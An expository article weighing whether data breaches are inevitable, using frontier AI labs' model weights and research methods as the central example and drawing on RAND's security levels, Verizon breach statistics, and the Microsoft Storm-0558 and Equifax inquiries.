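# The inevitability of data breaches and the assume-breach approach at frontier AI labs

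## What counts as a breach, and what AI labs have to lose

A data breach occurs when someone gains access to data that an organisation meant to keep from them. Many security professionals believe that any organisation with something worth stealing will eventually suffer one. That belief is the basis for "assume breach", the planning rule that an organisation should design and run its systems as if an intruder were already inside. The rule matters a good deal for frontier AI labs, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable AI models. Much of what they own consists of files, and they have no way to get a copy back once a thief has made one.

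Whether breaches really are inevitable depends on what the word "breach" covers, and people use it for several different events.

### From a stolen password to a copied database

Suppose an attacker sends an employee a fake login page and collects her password. This is already an *incident*, which is any event that harms or threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or systems. If the attacker tries the password and a second check stops him, such as a code sent to her phone, some organisations would record the incident and others would not. If the password works, the incident is also an *intrusion*, because he has access to a system he has no right to use, whether or not he takes anything.

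He then opens her mailbox and reads it. This is a *breach*, meaning confirmed unauthorised access to an organisation's data, or disclosure of it. Next he downloads the whole mailbox to his own machine. Copying data out is *exfiltration*. OpenSSF's *Exfiltration* (2025), an entry in an open-source security glossary, gives the US government's wording: "unauthorized transfer of information from a system". One of the emails contains the login for a customer database, and he copies that too. A newspaper would probably call the whole sequence one breach, but a defender who caught him right after the login would have had an intrusion and lost no data.

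Published figures rest on definitions that differ on these points. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), a yearly compilation of cases from almost a hundred contributors, counts a breach only when disclosure of data to an unauthorised party is confirmed. NIST, the US standards agency, lists a definition from the White House budget office that also covers cases where an outsider "potentially accesses" data or an authorised user opens it for an unauthorised purpose, but only if the data is personally identifiable. If an attacker spent an hour in a mailbox and the logs do not show what he opened, Verizon would not count a breach, but a federal agency probably would. The budget office's definition would not apply to a file of AI model weights that contains no personally identifiable data. Its definition of "incident" is also broad. As quoted in a bulletin from REN-ISAC (2017),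 a security information-sharing body for universities, it includes events that only "imminently" threaten a system, as well as simple violations of security policy.

Counting incidents instead of confirmed breaches can reverse a comparison between industries. Verizon's 2026 data include more than twice as many incidents in finance (3,809) as in healthcare (1,492), but fewer confirmed breaches in finance (1,300) than in healthcare (1,438).

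### Three readings of "inevitable"

The claim that breaches are inevitable may mean that every organisation will eventually suffer some intrusion, that an organisation should expect a breach in any given year, or that it will lose its *core asset*. A core asset is the data whose loss would do the organisation the most harm, such as a software company's signing key or a lab's unreleased model. People easily confuse these claims, and evidence for one often gives little support to the others.

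An intrusion can be close to certain in the long run and still unlikely in any one year. If the chance of an intrusion in one year is *p*, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one intrusion in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 10 per cent (an invented figure), that comes to 65 per cent over ten years and 96 per cent over thirty, but in any one year there will probably be no intrusion, and so no breach through one. The long-run certainty also depends on *p* holding steady. An organisation that started at 10 per cent and halved its risk every year would have only about a 19 per cent chance of ever suffering an intrusion. Few defenders could manage that against attackers who also improve, but the example shows that whether an intrusion is eventually close to certain depends on how attack and defence develop, and can't be settled by probability theory alone.

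A company can also be breached every year without losing its core asset. Suppose it has one breach a year, usually of something like a mailbox, a payroll file or a customer list, and one breach in a hundred reaches the core asset. The chance of losing that asset within ten years is then just under 10 per cent. The one-in-a-hundred figure is again invented, and most of the real disagreement is about the right figure for a given organisation.

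The risk also depends on how long the secret has to last. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the US research organisation RAND, notes that securing particular copies of a model no longer has any value once the developer has released it to the public. A lab that needed to guard a model for two years would face a risk of about 2 per cent on the same invented numbers.

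The three claims do not form a strict sequence, though, because an employee authorised to open a file can copy it to a memory stick, and the core asset is then lost without any intrusion. Verizon attributes 22 per cent of breaches in education and 5 per cent in manufacturing to internal actors, a category that includes people who made honest mistakes.

### What a frontier lab holds

*Model weights* are the numbers a model learns in training. Together with the software that runs them, they are enough to use the model. Producing them takes huge amounts of computing power, data and research. Nevo and colleagues cite reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Using stolen weights takes far less. The thief needs hardware to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which can perhaps be inferred from the structure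 of the weights. The developer can't monitor or restrict how the thief uses the model. A state might want the weights for intelligence work or to catch up with a rival country, a competitor would avoid the cost of training its own model, and a criminal would have a model that no provider could cut off.

The lab cannot undo any of this harm, because it cannot revoke a copy of the weights. It can only wait for the model to go out of date, which helps its commercial position more than it helps anyone the model could be used against. By 2024, Nevo and colleagues had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The lab's one natural advantage is that a frontier model's weights run to terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice or block than copying a short document.

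A rival can also take some of a model's value without touching the file. In *distillation*, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chris Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes the largest AI developers. In *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), his testimony to a US House subcommittee, he warned that distillation transfers the stronger model's capabilities but not its safeguards. The rival may be violating the provider's terms of service, but nobody has broken in, so this is not a breach under the definitions above.

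*Research code and methods* are harder to guard than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These insights are in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some are small enough to leak in a conversation at a party. They are also very valuable. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power that language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance, or roughly a threefold gain each year.

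The two RAND reports differ slightly on which loss is worse. Nevo and colleagues treat weights as the critical point to defend, because whoever holds them has a working model at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that some methods are in certain respects worth more than any single model, since a thief can apply them to successive generations of models, but that a stolen method is only useful to someone with the chips, data and engineers to act on it. This suggests that the answer depends on the thief. A criminal group would do better with the weights, while a state or a large company with its own data centres might prefer the methods. A lab cannot take back a leaked method, although the advantage it gives fades as other researchers discover it independently, which can take weeks or years.

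*Training data* is a less obvious target. Nevo and colleagues point out that developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, so a lab has less exclusive control over it. A competitor would mainly want the lab's work in selecting and cleaning the data. A stolen copy is as permanent as any other, but a thief who could have bought much of the material gains less from it.

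*User conversations* would interest a different set of people: extortionists, spies targeting a particular person, and competitors of the lab's business customers. Verizon found that source code was the most common type of data employees sent to outside AI tools their employers had not approved, and that research and technical documents appeared in 3.2 per cent of policy violations. A lab's chat logs therefore contain other companies' secrets as well as those of private individuals. A breach would harm mainly the users, and the lab could not undo that harm. It can delete old logs before anyone steals them, but if it pays a ransom after a theft, it gets only the thief's promise to delete the stolen copies.

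*Credentials* are the passwords, access keys and tokens that give access to everything else, so every kind of attacker wants them. They are the only item on this list that a lab can change after a theft to make the stolen copy worthless. That works only if the lab notices the theft and acts before the attacker does, and organisations are often slow. Verizon tracked weak passwords and faulty permissions in outside suppliers' cloud accounts and found that it took almost eight months for half of them to be fixed. In the running example, the employee can get a new password within minutes, but the attacker will still have the mailbox and the database.

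### Attackers, and RAND's five security levels

Attackers range from opportunists who try many targets to governments that spend years on one, with criminal groups and disloyal employees somewhere in between. RAND sorts attackers by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It then defines five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5, based on which attackers a system could likely stop.

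| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Rough scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and better hackers who attack at random | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort or looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has far less money but starts with access |
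| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND's wording is more cautious for the highest level. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most standard state operations, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority ones. RAND also says that the levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a lab's claim to have reached one is the lab's own judgement unless an outsider has checked it.

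RAND groups insiders with criminal gangs at SL3 because defending against either costs about the same, even though the measures only partly overlap. As a result, a lab at SL2 has not planned for insiders at all, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

RAND asked experts how likely a single operation would be to succeed with each of 38 kinds of attack on an average technology company with only basic defences. For social engineering, which means tricking staff as in the running example, the estimate was 40 to 60 per cent for amateurs and over 80 per cent for criminal groups and anyone stronger. For bribing an employee, it was at most 20 per cent for a lone professional and 60 to 80 per cent for a criminal group. An operation counted as a success if it made real progress towards the weights, even if it fell far short of obtaining them. The scores are rounded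 averages of opinion, and most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the attacks. RAND also notes that the chance of at least one attempt succeeding rises when many attackers try.

The table's budgets and headcounts date from 2024, and AI tools may have made small teams more capable since then. Meserole told Congress that relatively unsophisticated criminals were already selling ransomware they had written with AI.

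RAND judged in 2024 that SL5, the top of the scale, was "currently not possible" to reach and would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts it interviewed disagreed sharply about whether labs could keep out states. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop any attacker. Others claimed that no system could ever be a significant hurdle to a top-priority operation by a leading state, which implies that a lab would lose its core asset if such a state made stealing it a top priority.

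## The case that breaches are close to certain

Since at least 2010, senior American security officials had publicly made claims about computer networks in general similar to those of RAND's most pessimistic experts.

### Where "when, not if" came from

In December 2010, while WikiLeaks was releasing 250,000 US diplomatic cables, Debora Plunkett spoke at a cybersecurity forum. She ran the part of the National Security Agency (NSA) that protects the government's most sensitive networks. Fox News quoted her as saying that "there's no such thing as 'secure' any more" and that the most sophisticated adversaries would go unnoticed on the agency's networks. She said the NSA therefore had to build its systems "on the assumption that adversaries will get in". Mike McConnell, a former NSA director who had moved to the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, went further at the same event. He said that an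 outside inspection of major computer systems had found that adversaries had already penetrated every one of any consequence.

Security specialists were not surprised. eWeek described Plunkett's position as "old advice", and Rash (2010) wrote in *Taking Heed to NSA's Assumption on Security Breaches Is Sound First Step* that good layered security had always allowed for breaches. The following July, the security company RSA, which had suffered a well-known intrusion that year, held a summit with a trade group. According to Krebs on Security (2011), attendees concluded that keeping determined adversaries out was "not realistic" and that organisations should act as though they had already been breached.

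The best-known version appeared a month later in *Revealed*, a report by Dmitri Alperovitch for the security company McAfee. He wrote that he divided the world's 2,000 largest firms into "those that know they've been compromised and those that don't yet know". In March 2012 Robert Mueller, then director of the FBI, changed the line into a prediction. *FBI director*, Wohlsen's (2012) report for the Associated Press, quotes him telling a security conference that there were only two types of companies, "those that have been hacked, and those that will be". Michael Hayden, who had run both the NSA and the CIA, put it more bluntly that year. O'Reilly's *Assume breach*, an extract from a security textbook, quotes him: "Fundamentally, if somebody wants to get in, they're getting in. Alright, good. Accept that."

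These claims differ. Plunkett described an assumption for designing systems, which could be wise even if it were often false. Alperovitch made a claim about the past and exempted any organisation with nothing worth stealing, though people who repeat his claim tend to leave out that exemption. Mueller made a claim about the future. Hayden's claim covers only organisations that someone, presumably someone competent, wants to get into.

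His line is also very hard to refute, because a company that searches its network and finds no intruder counts as one that doesn't yet know. His report identified 72 victims over about five years from the log of a single server used by one group of attackers. Thirteen were defence contractors and 20 were government bodies. That is good evidence of a broad campaign against attractive targets, but it doesn't establish what share of all large firms had been hit. Alperovitch also had a commercial interest. SiliconANGLE (2012) reported that by May 2012 he was repeating the line at the launch of CrowdStrike, a security start-up with $26 million of investment. Plunkett had no such motive, since she was admitting to the limits of her own agency's defences.

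Still, Alperovitch was right that many victims don't know. Krebs on Security described a hedge fund where at least 15 computers were sending company data to intruders. A monitoring firm had phoned to warn the fund a month earlier but reached only an administrative assistant. None of 42 antivirus products initially recognised the first three malicious programs the intruders had installed. More recently, CISA (2023), the US government's cybersecurity agency, described a test in which its own team broke into an organisation with a "mature" security posture. The organisation never noticed, even when the team tried to trigger a response. This is only one organisation, but it had presumably prepared more than most.

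### One flaw is enough

The most familiar argument for expecting attackers to win is that they need only one way in, while defenders must close every one. Ross Anderson quantified this argument in his 2001 paper, *Why Information Security is Hard*. He supposed that a large product such as Windows 2000 contains a million bugs, and that a tester would need a billion hours on average to find any particular one. In his example, Paddy works for the IRA, wants the British Army's list of informers, and can test for 1,000 hours a year. Brian defends the army's computers and has the benefit of 10 million hours of testing a year.

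With a million bugs in the software, a tester finds one about every 1,000 hours, so Paddy, the attacker, has found one by the end of the year. Anderson says that Brian, the defender, has found 100,000 by then and has a 10 per cent chance of having found Paddy's. These figures seem to be a slip, because Brian's 10 million hours of testing would find 10,000 bugs and give him a 1 per cent chance (10 million hours divided by the billion hours it takes on average to find any particular bug). The corrected figures strengthen Anderson's point, since a defender with 10,000 times the attacker's resources would still miss the attacker's bug 99 times out of 100.

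Anderson considered three things that might reduce the attacker's advantage. First, perhaps only 1 per cent of bugs matter for security, in which case Paddy needs about 100 helpers, which is still far cheaper than defence. Second, a single fix might remove a whole class of bugs, as a better compiler could do for certain memory errors. Third, designers could make the security-critical part of the system small enough for testers to find all its bugs.

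Anderson's model shows how much the third could help. Suppose the part guarding the list of informers is a thousandth of the system and has 1,000 bugs, and that testing only this part makes each bug a thousand times quicker to find. Paddy still finds one bug a year. Brian now has ten times the hours needed, on average, to find any given bug, so the chance that he has missed Paddy's is about 1 in 22,000. The attacker's advantage therefore comes from the size of what the defender has to cover. Anderson doubted that software companies would build such a small core, because it would make work harder for developers who write applications for their systems.

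### Flaws that everyone knows about

Most attackers don't need to discover new software flaws, because many organisations are slow to fix even those that criminals are known to be using. According to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), a summary of the company's latest breach report, 31 per cent of breaches began with a software flaw, putting flaws ahead of stolen passwords for the first time in the report's 19 years. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that about 13,000 organisations had fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws on a US government list of those known to be exploited, down from 38 per cent a year earlier. The median time to a full fix had risen from 32 days to 43. These data predate the recent surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws.

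Verizon blames the growing number of flaws. Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026) quotes the report as saying there are often "too many vulnerabilities and not enough time" to patch them all. This is a weaker argument for inevitability than Anderson's, because an organisation with more staff or fewer systems could patch the known bugs, whereas nobody can patch one that only the attacker has found. The figures help to explain why breaches are common, but also suggest that much of the risk is avoidable.

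An attacker may not need to exploit a flaw. Gavin Reid, who managed incident response at Cisco, told a conference in 2011 that state-backed groups had no reason to use a rare, undiscovered flaw against a company if they could buy access to one of its already infected machines for $50.

### Staff who click and staff who leak

Attackers can also get in through people. The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* reports that 62 per cent of breaches involve a human element, which includes honest errors as well as trickery.

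Phishing emails trick people into opening a link or attachment. Techdirt's *Latest Report On Data Breaches* (2013) quotes Verizon's finding that three such emails gave an attacker a better than even chance of at least one click, and six gave an 80 per cent chance. If each recipient clicks with probability *q*, the chance of at least one click from *N* emails is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*. A click rate of about 23.5 per cent fits Verizon's results and gives a 93 per cent chance for ten emails. Tripwire, a security vendor, quotes Verizon's own figure for ten as "greater than 90%". Click rates vary, but an attacker can make up for a lower one by sending more emails. The software developer Jacob Kaplan-Moss took a later Verizon figure of 12 per cent and calculated that about 35 emails would give a 99 per cent chance. In the same data, the median time to the first click on an attachment was under four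 minutes, so a colleague who reports the email may well be too late.

A click is only a first step. The attacker in the earlier example still had to get past the code sent to the employee's phone.

The formula gives a less gloomy answer for employees who betray their organisation. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2013), in *Protecting Against Leakers*, put the number of people with top-secret or higher US clearances at up to 4 million. If each had even a one-in-a-million chance per year of leaking on the scale of Edward Snowden, the NSA contractor who had just done so, the chance of at least one such leak in any given year would be 98 per cent. Yet Schneier was surprised that there hadn't been dozens more Snowdens, so the true rate per person must be much lower. Even at one in a million, a company with 5,000 staff would face only about a 0.5 per cent chance of such a leak per year.

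That is probably too optimistic for a lab. Snowden made his leak public, whereas an employee who sells files to a foreign government wants to keep the sale secret. Cleared staff have also been vetted, and most have probably never been offered a bribe. RAND's experts thought a criminal group trying to bribe an employee would probably succeed at a company with basic defences. If they are even roughly right, the number of staff matters less than whether someone is trying to recruit them.

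### Suppliers

Organisations also give access to outsiders, such as cloud providers, software vendors and contractors. Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025) noted that the share of breaches involving a third party had doubled from 15 to 30 per cent in Verizon's 2025 report. It reached 48 per cent in 2026. Attackers didn't necessarily get in through the supplier each time, but a customer can't patch a supplier's machines or train its staff, and suppliers are often careless. Only 23 per cent of the third parties in Verizon's data had fully fixed the gaps in their use of second login checks on cloud accounts.

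Small risks from individual suppliers add up quickly. Suppose a company gives 50 suppliers some access to its systems, and each has a 2 per cent chance per year of a breach that lets the attacker through to the company. If those chances are independent, the company has a 64 per cent chance of at least one such breach in a year, even if its own defences are perfect. The 2 per cent figure is invented, and a company can reduce the risk by giving fewer suppliers access and limiting what each can reach.

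### Those who pay and those who suffer

Anderson's main argument in the 2001 paper was that security fails at least as much because of bad incentives as because of bad technology. In particular, he thought problems arise whenever the party able to protect a system is not the one who suffers when it fails.

His best example was cash machines. If an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove her wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden of proof fell on the customer, which made it almost impossible to win a dispute. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually faced widespread fraud. American banks suffered much less fraud, even though they spent less on security.

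Software companies have a similar problem. The first product to win a large share of a market tends to keep it, so companies have good reason to release early and fix security later, and many of the costs fall on customers. Buyers won't pay extra for security because they can't easily tell which products are secure, so sellers have little reason to provide it. Governments have mixed motives too. An intelligence agency that discovers a flaw in Windows can report it to protect its own citizens, or keep it secret and use it against people in other countries. Anderson expected agencies to lean towards secrecy, because they get credit for their own operations and rarely learn of foreign operations against their country.

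In *The Economics of Information Security*, a later survey of the research field that grew out of such work, Anderson and Moore conclude that incentives are becoming as important to dependable systems as technical design. According to TaoSecurity's *Notes from Talk by Michael Hayden* (2009), Hayden made the related point that private American organisations should no more be expected to defend themselves one by one against cyber threats than to run their own missile defences.

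The economic argument explains well why breaches keep happening even though people have known for decades how to prevent many of them, but it also implies that breaches are partly a choice. American banks did better than European ones because the law made them pay for their failures, which suggests that other organisations would also do better if they bore the cost. A frontier lab would lose much of the commercial value of a stolen model, but any harm the thief did with it would fall mostly on other people, so the lab has less reason to protect the model than society would like.

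### The two formulas

Arguments that breaches are close to certain usually end with a probability calculation. The formula for phishing emails also applies to machines, if *N* is the number of machines and *q* is the chance that an attacker can exploit any one of them. If a company has 10,000 machines, each with a 0.05 per cent chance of being exploitable, there is about a 99 per cent chance that at least one is, even though on average 9,995 of them are not.

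If the probability of an intrusion in any one year is *p*, the chance of at least one in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Over ten years, that chance is about 10 per cent if *p* is 1 per cent, 40 per cent if *p* is 5 per cent and 94 per cent if *p* is 25 per cent. Whether "when, not if" is a fair summary of the next decade therefore depends almost entirely on *p*, which has to come from measured breach rates.

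Both formulas assume that the events are independent. Machines in one company usually aren't, because they run the same software with the same settings. Suppose the 10,000 machines fall into 100 groups of 100 identical ones, and that within a group either all are exploitable or none are. There are then only 100 independent chances, and the probability that at least one machine is exploitable falls from 99 per cent to about 5 per cent. However, an attacker who can get into one machine in a group can get into all of them.

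The formula for years also assumes that every organisation faces the same constant risk. If one firm in five has a 25 per cent chance of an intrusion each year and the rest have none, the average chance is 5 per cent. After ten years, about 19 per cent of firms would have had an intrusion, but the formula gives 40 per cent when applied to the average. An organisation that applies an industry average to itself may therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate its own risk. A frontier lab probably belongs with the high-risk firms, because many capable attackers would like to steal from it.

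### From a way in to the core asset

Even if both formulas held exactly, they would only show that an intruder gets in somewhere. Alex Gaynor, in *The worst truism in information security*, argues that the one-flaw claim is false as people usually state it. It treats a system as secure only if it has no flaws, a standard no system of any size could meet. In practice, he says, a defender wins by making an attack cost more than the target is worth. Isolating programs from each other forces an attacker to find several flaws and chain them together. Monitoring can even reverse the claim, because a single mistake can expose an intruder who has to stay unnoticed at every step.

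The arithmetic can favour the defender here. If an intruder on an ordinary laptop needs four more steps to reach the core asset, and each works half the time, he gets there about 6 per cent of the time. But he can try again, and ten independent attempts would raise his chance to 48 per cent. Alperovitch thought this persistence was what made state-backed groups so dangerous. The outcome also depends on who learns more from a failed attempt. If the defender notices and repairs the weakness, the next attempt is harder, but if nobody notices, as in CISA's test, the attacker comes back knowing the network better.

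Gaynor's rule is also less reassuring for more valuable targets. He warns that a defender who plans for amateurs and then meets Russian military intelligence is "going to have a bad time". RAND's top category of attack has a budget of up to $1 billion, and a state might think a leading model was worth that. Making the theft of such a model unprofitable is much harder than doing the same for a customer list.

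These arguments support the claim that every large organisation with something worth stealing will eventually suffer some intrusion. Thousands of machines and staff, dozens of suppliers and unpatched software give attackers many chances, and the conclusion doesn't need the exact independence that the formulas assume. The claim is weaker for a small organisation that few people want to attack. The arguments don't show that an organisation should expect a breach in any given year, because none of them supplies a value for *p*. They also don't show that an organisation will lose its core asset. Hayden may be right that a determined state will get into a lab's network, but whether it steals the weights depends on how hard it is to get from an ordinary employee's laptop to the machines that hold them.

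## The case that serious breaches can be prevented

In 2011 Dmitri Alperovitch claimed that large firms had intruders they either knew about or had yet to find. He later became deputy chair of the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a public-private panel that investigated major cyber incidents. In 2024 he and the chair signed the opening message of the board's report on a break-in at Microsoft. The message states that "this intrusion should never have happened".

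People who reject the inevitability claim rely on findings like this one to argue that most large breaches result from failures the victim knew about or should have known about. They also argue that saying "when, not if" lets managers blame bad luck for the results of their own decisions. Official inquiries into two famous cases show what investigators mean by "preventable", though two cases can't establish what is true of most breaches.

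### How intruders read the State Department's email

In May and June 2023 a Chinese espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary. When someone logs in to a cloud email account, the provider gives her browser a token, a digital pass carrying the provider's signature. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) explains that Storm-0558 had one of the secret keys Microsoft used to make those signatures, so it could forge its own tokens. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it work for business and government mailboxes too. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

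Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and intended to retire it in March 2021. Staff replaced consumer keys by hand, but Microsoft stopped replacing them after a major outage linked to that process. It had no alarm for keys that were too old. Its system for business customers already replaced keys automatically, but Microsoft hadn't extended this to the consumer system. The State Department, not Microsoft, noticed the intrusion, through an alert its own staff had written. The alert relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence.

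Investigators have linked Storm-0558 to a 2009 campaign against Google and more than two dozen other companies, in which the intruders studied how their targets managed login keys. The Board also found that the other major cloud providers had since worked to address this threat in the design of their systems. Each remedy below was already in use at one or more major providers.

| Weakness at Microsoft | Remedy | Likely effect on the 2023 attack |
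|---|---|---|
| A seven-year-old key still worked | Replace keys often and automatically | The stolen key would have expired |
| The mail service accepted passes that Microsoft had never issued | Record every pass and check against the record | Forged passes would have failed |
| One key signed passes for all consumer accounts | Give each customer a separate key | The thief could have opened far fewer mailboxes |
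| Different services used different software to check passes | Use the same software everywhere | Business mail would have been less likely to accept a consumer key |
| Microsoft did too little to protect stored keys | Keep keys in isolated systems | The key would have been harder to steal |

Only the last row concerns the theft of the key. The other remedies limit what a thief can do with a stolen key, so they are containment, even though they would have prevented the breach of the State Department's mailboxes. Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the key was stolen, including an insider and an attacker with a quantum computer, and after nine months it still didn't know. The Board could therefore hardly show that more care would have stopped the theft, but it had much better grounds for saying that the thief could have been kept out of people's email.

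In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed another intrusion, by a group that the US government attributes to Russian foreign intelligence. The group gained access to email accounts of senior Microsoft staff and to some source code. The Board took the intrusion as a further sign of weak security at Microsoft, but someone who thinks breaches are inevitable could just as easily cite it as evidence for that view.

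### Equifax, and the problem of hindsight

In 2017 attackers stole data on 148 million people, nearly half the US population, from the credit-reporting company Equifax. The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018), which summarises a 14-month investigation by the committee's Republican staff, calls the breach "entirely preventable".

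IT World Canada's *Congress report* quotes congressional staff on what went wrong at Equifax. The company left a known critical flaw unpatched for 145 days. It hadn't segmented its network, which helped the attackers reach and remove large amounts of data. It couldn't see the data leaving because a digital certificate it needed to inspect encrypted traffic had expired 19 months before anyone discovered the breach. According to Fortune's *Equifax Hack Lasted for 76 Days, Compromised 148 Million People* (2018), the attack lasted two and a half months. The House Oversight Committee found that Equifax had let more than 300 certificates lapse, including 79 it used to monitor critical parts of the business. The committee also blamed unclear lines of authority, which kept the company from carrying out its own security policies.

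Hindsight makes findings like these look stronger than they are. An investigator knows which flaw the attackers used, but the staff had to pick it out from all the other unpatched flaws. Slow patching is also so common, according to Verizon's figures, that an investigator could probably find serious failings at many companies that nobody has attacked.

Some error is also very likely, even in a careful organisation. Suppose a company makes 200 important security decisions and has a 99 per cent chance of getting each one right. If the decisions are independent, it has an 87 per cent chance of making at least one mistake. If a mistake led to a breach, an investigator could truthfully say that the mistake was avoidable. Alperovitch's two views are therefore consistent, because every breach may be preventable even though some breach is likely.

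A serious breach usually takes more than one mistake. If an attack succeeds only when four defences all fail, and each fails independently 10 per cent of the time, it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. Microsoft's failures were probably not independent. The Cyber Safety Review Board conceded that any one of them might be understandable, but thought that together they pointed to a corporate culture that gave security too low a priority. A company with such a culture is likely to have several weak defences at once, but it can strengthen several of them together by changing its priorities.

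The hindsight objection is stronger for Equifax's unpatched flaw than for its expired certificates, because a company can know that its monitoring equipment should be working without predicting where an attack will come from. The objection is weaker still for Microsoft, because its rivals had the same warning from 2009 and acted on it before 2023. But the Board compiled its list of remedies from several providers, and learned about many of those remedies from the providers themselves. It didn't show that any single rival had all of them or would have withstood the same attack.

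### What Microsoft says it has changed

Microsoft announced a company-wide security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, while the Board was still investigating. In *Building security that lasts*, Russinovich, one of Microsoft's deputy security chiefs, writes that the effort is equivalent to 34,000 engineers. He reports that executives' pay now depends partly on security performance, and that by February 2025 improvements such as 100 per cent enforcement of multi-factor login (a second check besides the password) had held for months.

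He also admits that earlier improvements did not last, because teams would meet their targets and then repeat the same mistakes in new projects. One weakness that let users cross from one customer's part of the cloud into another's came back after Microsoft had fixed it. It stayed fixed only once the company had settled who was responsible for it. Microsoft now tries to enforce such fixes automatically.

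Joyce (2024), a member of the Board, gave some early support for Microsoft's account in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, where he wrote that he had seen "significant effort" by the company to improve its foundations. This evidence shows that Microsoft has done many of the things a company would do to prevent another such breach, but not how much less likely one has become.

### A forecast with no deadline

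"When, not if" also has a logical problem. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that a prediction with no date can come true but can never be proved false. Suppose a security expert warns that a thief will eventually guess the six-character password on your bank account. However many years pass without a theft, the expert can reply that it hasn't happened yet. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, had used a six-character password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that doesn't refute the warning either.

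The prediction "you will be breached" can't be disproved either, even by a company that has gone thirty years without a breach. Adding a vague condition makes this problem worse. Herley's example is "given a sufficiently motivated attacker", because nobody can convincingly show that an attacker met this condition. Michael Hayden's remark that anyone who really wants to get in will get in has the same weakness, because Hayden can say that any attacker who failed didn't want it enough.

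Herley's main target was security advice. To disprove "you must do X to be secure", someone would need to find a secure system that doesn't do X, but no observation can show that a system is secure. The list of rules therefore grows as new attacks appear, and no evidence can justify removing a rule. The resulting demands can be absurd, as with the advice to use a different random password for every account. Someone with 100 accounts and 40-bit passwords would have to memorise 4,525 bits, as much as the first 1,362 digits of pi. The passwords account for 4,000 of those bits, and matching them to the right accounts takes about 525 more.

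The inevitability claim may still be true even though nobody can test it as stated, and large organisations do give attackers many chances. Its defenders could make it testable by adding a deadline. For example, breach statistics could test the forecast that at least half of companies of a given size will have a confirmed breach within ten years.

Herley's argument also weakens the claim that a breach could have been prevented. No observation of Equifax could refute "Equifax could have prevented this", because the claim is about something that never happened. He proposes stating in advance the conditions under which a measure should make a difference, then checking whether organisations that adopt it come to less harm. He warns that this is difficult when the harm is rare. If an attack hits one user in a million each year, researchers would probably have to follow millions of users for several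 years to see whether a defence works. There are too few frontier labs to test a defence against the theft of model weights this way.

### Attacks that good design rules out

If a whole type of attack stopped working, that would be better evidence that serious breaches can be prevented. Some defences are designed to achieve this, and they don't depend on staff being careful.

When the employee typed her password into a fake login page, a code sent to her phone stopped the attacker, but a better attacker would have asked her for the code too and entered it on the real site within seconds. A hardware security key prevents this. This small device signs a message tied to the address of the website the browser is visiting, so a signature made for the fake site doesn't work on the real one. The attacker can't get a working login this way, however many of his emails staff click on. The Cyber Safety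 Review Board lists hardware-backed login checks among the changes Google made to protect its identity systems.

An attacker can still wait until the employee has logged in and then steal the token from her computer. Storm-0558 did this to Microsoft in 2021. It had apparently infected the device of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, a company Microsoft had recently bought. It captured the engineer's token and replayed it to enter Microsoft's corporate network. A security key protects the login, so it wouldn't help against someone who copies the token afterwards. The Board argues that providers can eliminate this attack as well, by binding each token to a particular session or request so that a copy doesn't work anywhere else. Amazon's cloud service goes further. Each request made with a customer's access key carries a signature that authorises only that action, instead of such a token.

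A company can also remove the secrets that attackers look for. In *Making opportunistic cyberattacks harder by design*, Microsoft describes replacing passwords stored in programs with identities that its cloud platform verifies. When a program needs access to something, the platform issues a token for that purpose, so the program has no password to leak. Because more than 450 Microsoft services share the same foundations, a defence added there protects all of them. Microsoft gives no figures for how many attacks this has stopped.

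Developers can similarly remove a whole class of software flaws at once, as Anderson suggested. Programs in older languages such as C can read or write outside the memory set aside for them, and attackers use such errors to take control of a machine. Memory-safe languages such as Rust check for these errors and block them, unless the programmer deliberately turns the checks off. Using them leaves fewer flaws for anyone to find, including people searching with AI tools. It doesn't help with old code that nobody has rewritten, or with other kinds of mistakes. Microsoft's failure to tell consumer keys from business keys was a logic error, which a programmer can make in any language.

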